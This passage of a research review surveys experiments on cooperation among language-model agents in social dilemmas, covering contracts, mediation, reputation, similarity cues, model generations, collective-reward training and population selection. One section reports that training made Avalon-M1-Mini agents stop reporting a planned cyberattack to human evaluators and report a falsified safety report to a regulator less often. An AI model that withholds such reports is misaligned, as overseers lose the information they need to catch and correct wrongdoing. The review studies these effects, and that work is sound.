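| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

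Repetition did nearly as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game. It did worse in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, perhaps because a contract can penalize a free-rider without hurting the other contributor.

Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and it worked even less well when models saw a fuller record of past behavior. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent therefore gained little from a good record, and an agent that punished a defector by defecting added a defection to its own record.

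Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents use a mechanism better when they can easily see how it changes their decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation record. The models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. Showing agents fewer past rounds seemed to help. In the prisoner's dilemma with the fuller record, the average score was 0.54 when agents saw two past rounds, 0.36 with three and 0.41 with four.

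But difficulty reading the record can't explain everything. With the simpler record, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.54 when the chance of another round fell from 0.9 to 0.7. A lower chance of future rounds should make a selfish player less cooperative, so the models were not weighing later rounds as the theory assumes.

The ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. Tewolde notes that reputation might have done better if the agents could have agreed on a social norm for interpreting the records.

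### Reasoning and model generation

The next table shows each model's own score, averaged over the four games. A score measures points earned, so contract payments can raise it above 1.

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
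| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Reasoning made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. The versions with and without reasoning scored almost the same with no mechanism, with repetition, and with mediation. With contracts, the version without reasoning earned slightly more. The reasoning version did better under both kinds of reputation, but by less than the margin of error. Unlike most of the 2025 comparisons, this one holds the model fixed, but it covers only one model at one level of effort.

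The gap between generations was much larger under mediation. GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o often failed to delegate, even when it had worked out that delegating was its best option. It was the most cooperative model when cooperating lowered its score, but the least cooperative when doing so would have earned it points.

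The mediation and contract scores also depend on how well the models designed and chose rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the other two games the rate was about 22 points lower, partly because GPT-4o's proposals tended to fail. Bad proposals often did no harm, because a group needs only one good rule and enough members who recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

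When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium play, and rarely fairness or social norms. They cooperated because the rules made it in their interest. That differs from upholding a norm that members have to enforce themselves, as the agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' sanctioning groups had to do.

### Selection among the six models

People who deploy agents may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. All six models began with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, model i's share x_i changed to

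x_i · exp(0.1 f_i) / Σ_j x_j · exp(0.1 f_j),

where f_i is the model's average payoff against the current population. Small advantages add up quickly under this rule. If one model steadily earns 0.1 points more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over the whole run.

| Mechanism | Average score at the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
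| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation, because partners changed every round and there were no fixed match-ups to score.)

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and with it nearly all the cooperation. Selection favoured models that cooperated well with one another when a mechanism was in place. The score for repetition in the public goods game rose the most, from 0.33 to 0.99, so its low starting value came largely from mixing models that could sustain cooperation with models that couldn't.

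A high initial score did not guarantee survival. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began as the second-best earner in the mixed population but was second-worst by the end.

The simulation only changes the shares of six existing models, so it doesn't allow for a new agent built or trained to exploit a mediator or a contract. Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative opponents among the things still to test.

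### Telling models how similar their partner is

A different approach keeps the game the same but gives the players information about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The prompt again told each model to maximise its own points.

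Whether similarity is a reason to cooperate is a matter of dispute in philosophy. According to causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. A player can't affect what a separate partner does, so defection is best however alike the two are. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Let s be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the player, and suppose that otherwise the partner cooperates with some fixed probability q. The expected payoffs are

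- cooperate: 2s + (1 − s) · 2q
- defect: s + (1 − s)(1 + 2q)

The difference is 2s − 1, whatever q is, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when s is above 50%.

Six of the nine models roughly followed this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Even at 100%, its stated reasoning was that both players would identify the dominant action and take it. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity increased further. GPT-4o randomised at every level.

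Changing the payoffs gave further evidence that some models were doing this calculation. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2, and defecting against a cooperator still earned one point more, the threshold fell to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

Kundu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high. At every level, it cooperated when similarity was high and defected when it was low. More effort mainly made the switch sharper. At low effort the change was gradual, while at high effort Gemini defected below 50% similarity and cooperated above it, in line with the calculation. More reasoning therefore made Gemini more cooperative above the threshold and less cooperative below it.

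Cooperation was harder to achieve in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game, the calculated threshold is also 50% similarity, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

The models also relied too heavily on the score. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how a partner makes decisions. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Someone could exploit such agents by inventing a similarity score.

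When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to tests of moral judgement or personality, pairs achieved 71% to 73% of the possible gain from cooperation. Pairs achieved about 2% with scores from a difficult academic exam, on which the models' answers rarely matched. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the moral and personality versions would rank behind both repetition, which scored 0.77, and mediation, which scored 0.83. The paper ranks them second among the known mechanisms, just above mediation, by comparing their results in that one game with CoopEval's averages over four games.

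### Did the instruction cause the defection?

The models in both studies were all told to maximise their own points, so a critic could say that this instruction caused the selfishness the studies found.

Tewolde and colleagues reply that game theory assumes a player's payoffs capture everything the player cares about, and that without this assumption the games would not be real dilemmas. Tewolde adds that on an open platform, agents from many companies will serve users with different aims, so a designer can't assume that they all have moral instructions, or that such instructions will survive pressure to earn more. It therefore makes sense to test a mechanism on agents that are trying to win.

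The reply is a better justification for testing the mechanisms than for treating the baseline results as evidence that the models' character has changed. The prompt gave the models a selfish goal, so their near-universal defection shows that newer models can identify a dominant action and act on it. It doesn't show what they would do without an assigned goal, which is what the 2025 studies measured.

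The instruction can't fully explain the defection, though. GPT-4o received it and still cooperated about half the time, perhaps out of confusion. Most of the models in the similarity study also received it, and they cooperated fully once they believed their partner reasoned as they did. Neither study ran its newer models without the instruction, so it is unknown how much of their defection comes from it.

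## Differences between developers, model generations and training methods

The newer models in CoopEval defected almost every time, but they were prompted to maximise their own points. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models the rules, the payoffs and the number of rounds, but no goal. Some still defected nearly every time, while others cooperated in most rounds.

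### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They played 38 games, which included auctions, bargaining and coordination problems as well as social dilemmas, in 51,906 trials, most of which lasted ten rounds. The program labelled the options with random letters and shuffled their order, so a model that always picked the first option wouldn't look cooperative.

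The models had fairly similar strategic skills but varied far more in how often they cooperated. In one test of strategic depth, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick 50 should pick 33, one who expects 33 should pick 22, and so on down to zero. Scores on such tests ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, and coordination rates from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

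| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

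These rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. Full cooperation isn't always the best outcome. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each, but their recorded cooperation rate would be only 50%.

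Affonso stresses three trends: OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, Google's small models became much more cooperative, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small one. The first two trends are less clear among larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3 and nearly as often as GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro, the model it replaced. The comparison of OpenAI's small models mixes Minis and Nanos, though cooperation fell within both sizes.

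The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* give some independent support for a change over time. *LLMs Show Strategic Personalities in 140K Prisoner’s Dilemma Tests* reports that in these tournaments OpenAI's models tended to cooperate even when partners exploited them, while Gemini was ruthless. The older small models in the table show the same order, but the newer ones reverse it, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

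### Does the developer explain the gap?

Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation does. The supplementary table cited for this claim contains only averages for each developer, not a regression that compares the explanations. Affonso notes in the supplement that there are too few models per developer for formal tests.

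A rough calculation from the published rates doesn't support the claim. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between them, but randomly sorting them into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Splitting the models into the nine that Affonso treats as frontier models and the other sixteen accounts for 36%, while a random split would account for about 4%. Size is at least as plausible an explanation as developer.

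However, the nine frontier models also faced different opponents. The other sixteen played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit for tat, with five trials planned for each pairing. The frontier models played only the programs, once each. This matters because most of the models reciprocate, cooperating less when their opponents defect.

Claude shows how much difference this could make. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku had responded in the same way to opponents as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round, up from 37%. The gap between the two models would then shrink from about 31 points to 17. (This may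 correct too much, since some of Haiku's opponents were retaliating for its own defections.)

GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate remains low after the same correction. It cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so the low rate reflects the model itself rather than its opponents' behavior.

The number of trials also varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash played 616 trials of the cooperation games, which gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, while Gemini 3.1 Pro played 56, which gives a margin of about 10. These margins are small enough to separate Opus from GPT-5 Nano, but too large to rank Anthropic's four larger models.

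Developers don't publish their full training recipes, so even a real difference between their models wouldn't reveal its cause. Affonso suggests that Anthropic gives its models a consistent character by training them on a written set of principles, and found that their written reasoning used similar vocabulary across sizes and versions. OpenAI's models resembled other companies' models more than one another. These findings fit the suggestion, but many other differences in data and training could also explain them. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel also report large differences among seven frontier models, across more than 200,000 decisions.

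### The same models with reasoning on and off

Three pairs in the survey allow a more direct test of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 39.8% and 39.3%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more often than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%).

The Gemini and Claude differences are within the margin of error. Each version played more than 500 trials, enough to rule out a drop in cooperation of more than about 6 points if the trials were independent. Thinking raised the strategic-depth scores in all three pairs, so these models became better strategists without becoming noticeably less cooperative.

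DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more often than V3 overall because it was more likely to cooperate after its partner defected (22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3). It cooperated slightly less often than V3 after its partner had cooperated, so its choices depended less on how its partner behaved.

Li and Shirado found that the reasoning model cooperated less in all fifteen of their comparisons, but they used one-shot games. In a ten-round game with a partner who retaliates, even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate in most rounds, so reasoning needn't lower average cooperation.

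One of their larger drops may also be partly due to the order of the options. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of their 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation was always Option A. In a ten-round game where the options were shuffled and labelled with random letters, it cooperated in only 12.8% of first rounds. The games and prompts differed in other ways, but the promise of nine more rounds should have made cooperation more attractive.

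Reasoning also makes the trends across generations harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Nano reason by default, unlike the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The survey's catalogue nevertheless lists all of these models as non-thinking. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models therefore fell at the same time as they began to reason by default. But Google's Gemini 3 models also reason by default and cooperated more than their predecessors. If reasoning contributed to both changes, its effect must depend on what else the developer trained the model to do.

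### Cooperating when nobody can retaliate

The models knew that each game would last ten rounds, so one that cooperated only to protect future cooperation should have defected by round ten at the latest. People still cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds, by Affonso's account of earlier experiments. Some of the models did so far more often:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
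| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The decline in Opus 4.6's cooperation rate between rounds one and nine probably has little to do with the end of the game. Some of its opponents were programs that defect often or always, and Opus stopped cooperating with opponents that defected. Notably, its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten.

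Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Opus in round nine, then defected in the last round of all 61 games, which is the highest-scoring plan against tit for tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating throughout earns 30 points and defecting only in round ten earns 32. Defecting in rounds nine and ten earns 30, because tit for tat retaliates in round ten. Gemini therefore reasoned back one step from the end, and defecting any earlier would have lowered its score.

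Affonso interprets Claude's last-round cooperation as a terminal value, something the model pursues for its own sake. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" about 4.7 times per thousand words of reasoning, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano, and the Claude models still referred to fairness in the final round. But Affonso acknowledges that Claude may not apply backward induction to these games. A model that habitually copied its partner's previous move, without considering the game's end, would produce much the same numbers.

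The reasoning in round ten could help distinguish a model acting on a value from one acting on habit. The first might note that defecting would now earn more and still decline to do it, while the second might never consider the higher payoff. Counting words like "fairness" can't separate these cases.

If Sonnet 4.5's cooperation reflects a value, instructions easily override it. When Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points, it defected in nearly all of their one-shot dilemmas. In the survey, where it had no assigned goal, it opened every game by cooperating.

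While future rounds still matter, an agent that cooperates strategically can behave just like one that values cooperation itself. A pair of strategic cooperators also loses few points if their cooperation breaks down only at the very end. Two players who behave like Gemini 3 Pro would earn 28 points each in the standard game, compared with 30 each for two who never defect. But each might anticipate the other's final defection and defect earlier. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs, which don't plan ahead, so the survey doesn't show whether its cooperation would break down earlier with a partner that does.

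### A model trained on collective rewards

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, to work in organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files and a message board while working on tasks such as writing software or analysing investments. The company also tested the model's cooperation as training went on.

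The training method, reinforcement learning from collective rewards, scores the organisation as a whole. If r_{i,k,t} is the reward that agent k earns at point t of attempt i, the score for that attempt is

R_i = Σ_k Σ_t r_{i,k,t}.

For most tasks, the system compares sixteen attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − R̄)/s,

where R̄ is the average score of the sixteen attempts and s is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything that every agent wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. A specialist that contributed nothing to a successful attempt gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem.

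An agent therefore never gains at a colleague's expense during training. If the model treated a public goods game the same way and counted everyone's points as its own, it would contribute everything. It did become more helpful within its own organisations, where the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate in its reasoning rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Its behaviour in the public goods game was much less steady. Without punishment, average contributions were 49% of the endowment after 50 training steps, 81% after 100, 31% after 150 and 51% after 200. Groups began generously at every stage of training, but from step 150 on, 71% of runs ended with nobody contributing in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100.

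Testing only at steps 50 and 200 would have shown no real change. The fall between steps 100 and 150 was as large as the difference between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's survey. Developers usually release only a few versions of each generation, so some apparent trends between generations could depend on when training stopped.

When Zarov and colleagues added a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every step they tested. At step 150, this was more than 60 percentage points higher than without punishment, so the model still contributed when others could enforce it. In Teo and Bin Tareaf's experiments, by contrast, punishment failed to raise contributions and often lowered them. The *Avalon-M1* results do not include earnings for these games, and frequent punishment could have cancelled out the benefit, as it did for o3-mini at high effort.

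### More caution, and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning accompanied a decline in cooperation in another game, the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six of them choose it, and hunting a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. If everyone else hunts the stag, a selfish agent does best by hunting it too, so the game isn't a social dilemma like the public goods game.

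The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Meanwhile, each agent's reasoning grew from about 700 words to 1,100. By step 150, nearly all agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but openly self-interested language did not increase.

An agent's caution can be reasonable if the others are cautious too. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag 56% of the time, an agent that joins the hunt will find the five partners it needs only about a third of the time. But every agent that switches to the hare for this reason makes the hunt less likely to succeed. As with the long records in Liu and colleagues' games, each agent may judge the others accurately while helping to cause the behaviour it expects.

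The agents also did little to help agents outside their own group. In a game between two teams of four, they spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team at step 50 and 10% to 12% by the end. They mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% of their tokens into the pool that benefited all eight agents.

Only the shared fishery remained stable throughout. The agents asked for about as much as the sustainable quota stated in their instructions, and the stock never collapsed. This resembles the GovSim runs in which a sentence stating the limit helped weaker models avoid collapse, and it doesn't show that the agents could have worked out a limit themselves.

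A cooperative norm also needs members who act when others break it, and in some settings Avalon-M1-Mini became less likely to do this during training. In one scenario, other agents pressed it to join a cyberattack that would help them pass a test. It refused at every stage of training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. In another, at least 99% of its agents refused to sign a falsified safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to about 37%, returned to 68% by step 190 and then fell to 53% at step 200.

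Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. They did not train a comparison model on the same tasks with individual rewards, so it is unclear whether the collective reward caused this decline or the changes in the games. The mix of tasks also changed during the run, and the time limit rose from two hours to more than five.

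The caution may also come from a separate training objective that Zarov and colleagues used for some long tasks, such as trading and betting. They wanted agents to be more risk-averse in those tasks, so the objective rewards growth in wealth and heavily penalises near-ruin. A model trained this way might well prefer a guaranteed hare, whatever it had learned about sharing rewards. Repeating the training without that objective would test this. The forward-looking fine-tuning of Mistral-7B changed far less at once, and it raised cooperation in all four games.

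## Large populations in which users copy the most successful agents

Training can make a model more cooperative, but users decide which models to run. If enough of them choose the model that earns the most, which was o1 in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, a population can become selfish without any model changing.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each run one agent and copy the most successful agents. Their motivating example is an online service that slows down for everyone when too many AI assistants send it requests. The assistants don't know who the others are and can't negotiate with them, and they act too quickly for users to approve each decision. A user can only pick a model and give it a general instruction.

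### Strategies written before the game

The study used three small, recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each wrote strategies in plain language, half under a selfish instruction (with words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic") and half under a collective one (with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial"). The same model then turned each description into Python code, which played the game without calling the model again. This approach made groups of up to 256 agents practical, and it lets a developer read a strategy before anyone uses it.

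The strategies played three games of 20 rounds, with two options in each round:

- In the public goods game, a player contributes 1 point or keeps it, and the multiplier is 2.
- In the collective-risk game, a player gives up 1 point or keeps it. If at least half the group give up their points, a disaster is averted and everyone receives 2 points.
- In the common-pool game, a player takes a restrained share of a stock or twice as much. A full stock recovers completely if everyone is restrained, and disappears for good if everyone takes double.

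After each round, players learn how many others cooperated but not which ones. Willis and colleagues measure the result as welfare efficiency, where 0% is the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% is the highest. In the public goods game, this equals the percentage of cooperative choices.

The instruction didn't fully determine how a strategy behaved. Of the three models, Gemini produced the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones. When strategies played only against others from the same model, Gemini's held up best as the selfish share grew, especially in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues attribute this mainly to how often Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated in the first round. In the collective-risk game, no model's strategies averted the disaster in groups of 64 with a selfish majority.

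Even the choice of synonym affected the strategies. In the common-pool game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that resembled their selfish ones more than those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### How users copy one another

In each generation, users play several games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares earnings with a randomly chosen peer. If the user earned π_i and the peer earned π_j, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard form of the copying rule gives the probability of copying the peer as

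1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))).

The number β sets how strongly earnings influence the decision. At β = 1, the study's main setting, a user has a 55% chance of copying a peer who earned 0.2 more and a 45% chance of copying one who earned 0.2 less. Users often copy someone who did worse, but the small bias toward higher earners adds up over many generations. They copy the peer's model and type of instruction but not the peer's code, which they usually can't see.

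The following results are from simulations with sixteen games per generation. Willis and colleagues found little difference when they used four.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with a collective instruction | Most common choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 63% | 40% | Selfish Claude and selfish Gemini, 26% each |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 10% | Selfish GPT, 66% |
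| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 19% | Selfish Claude, 37%; selfish GPT, 33% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | Selfish GPT, 79% |
| Common pool | 4 | 90% | 54% | Selfish and collective Gemini, 42% each |
| Common pool | 64 | 14% | 20% | Selfish Claude, 36%; selfish GPT, 31% |

Groups of 64 did badly in every game. In the collective-risk game they scored 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. That baseline is above zero because zero is the score for the worst outcome, in which 31 players give up their points and the group misses the threshold by one.

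When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4 in the common-pool game with groups of four, 87% of users ended up with selfish Gemini agents, yet welfare efficiency was still 94%. As in GovSim, an agent can look after a shared stock for selfish reasons.

### Why larger groups did worse

Part of the explanation is that free-riding is more advantageous in a larger group. The public goods multiplier stayed at 2 for every group size, so a contributed point returns 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss per point nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. In the common-pool game, one player who takes double from a full stock reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by only 0.8% in a group of 64, so the damage barely affects an overuser in the large group.

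A single player also has less influence on what the others do. GPT's most typical collective strategy in the public goods game cooperates as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. One player's choice can easily decide whether a group of four reaches that level but rarely does so in a group of 64, so a player in the larger group can usually free-ride without causing the others to stop cooperating.

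Lucky groupings could favor cooperation in small groups, but they probably weren't what sustained it here. If half the users have collective agents, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only collective agents, and the members of those groups will earn a lot and attract imitators. An all-collective group of 64 would almost never form. Playing sixteen games instead of four, however, averages out much of this luck, and it barely changed the results.

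In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of human players but kept the payoffs the same for universal cooperation, universal defection and a lone player who did the opposite of everyone else. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to players being less certain what the others would do. A similar experiment with language-model strategies would show how much of the decline comes from the fixed multiplier.

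Stronger copying reduced welfare efficiency, but group size mattered more. In public goods groups of 64, efficiency was 19% with weak copying (β = 0.25) and 1% with strong copying (β = 4). In groups of four, the figures were 71% and 49%.

The effect of anonymity is harder to judge. In an earlier version of the paper, the models were told that they could observe every player's past actions, and groups of 64 still became selfish. But knowing who defected is little help when players can respond only by ceasing to cooperate with the whole group. The ban on negotiation may matter more. Copying high earners spreads free-riding only when free-riders earn the most, and in CoopEval's replicator simulations, the same kind of selection by earnings favoured cooperative models once players could use contracts or mediators.

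The simulation also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, either of which could slow the drift. Because every agent's strategy is fixed code, an agent can't reconsider its approach when the group is failing unless its author anticipated the problem.

### Do newer models produce worse societies?

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) summarises this study's finding as "Newer models, worse societies", and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) describes it in much the same way. The current text of the study can't support this claim about model generations, because it compares three recent models and no older ones.

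The earlier version did include two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, which it compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The newer and older models also differed in developer and size, so age was only one possible reason for any difference in their results.

The claim also applies only to agents told to put individual gain first. A model that follows that instruction better will harm its group more, even if it is no more selfish by disposition. With collective instructions, only Claude's strategies achieved the best outcome in the common-pool game at every group size. The earlier version is therefore better evidence that capable models follow both kinds of instruction well than that new models are less cooperative.

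The most successful model also changed between versions. In the earlier version, Claude's selfish strategies (then called "exploitative") were the most common at the end of all 100 public goods simulations at both group sizes. In the current version, GPT's selfish strategies dominate the large public goods groups. Willis and colleagues changed the models, the prompts and the copying rule, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. The effect of group size appeared in both versions, with welfare efficiency of only 5% to 20% in the earlier groups of 64.

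Zúñiga Bolívar compared model generations more directly, using a method from a 2025 paper by Willis and others. Models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a population of twelve agents, four with each attitude, higher earners were more likely to replace others, and the process continued until only one attitude remained. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini.

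This is evidence against a general decline in cooperation from one generation to the next, at least in pairs. It doesn't contradict the results for large groups, because retaliation is easier to direct at a defector in a pair, and matches of 1,000 rounds give it plenty of time to work.

Zúñiga Bolívar also asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies, which comes closer to testing the effect of more reasoning. Rewriting raised the scores of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies scored 61% as much as its cooperative ones before rewriting and 91% after, and the share of runs they took over rose from 2% to 23%. But when two of these aggressive strategies played each other, their average score rose from 1.00 to 2.43 points a round. Mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 3, so Claude seems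 to have improved its aggressive strategies largely by making them cooperate more. With GPT-5.4 Mini, rewriting increased the share of runs that cooperative strategies won from 53% to 70%.

### Generations of agents in a donor game

Selection by earnings can also increase cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran populations of twelve agents through ten generations of a donor game. Each agent starts a generation with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. The two never meet again, so the donor can't expect the recipient to repay it. The donor can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, going back at most three steps.

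After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes a modified strategy. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. The recipients in round one would have 30 units each, and every later round would double the amount passed on. Because gains compound, small differences in generosity lead to very large differences in final wealth.

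All agents in a population used the same model, and each model had five runs. Cooperation grew across generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined in all five GPT-4o runs. In each model's best run, the average share that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation began by donating 20%, while one from the tenth began with 6%.

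Cooperation also failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents donated an average of 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. These results fit that suggestion, but if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would still have the highest starting donations by chance one time in ten.

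In another version, a donor could spend some of its units to remove twice as many from the recipient. The three models used this option very differently:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Substantial increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Substantial decrease |

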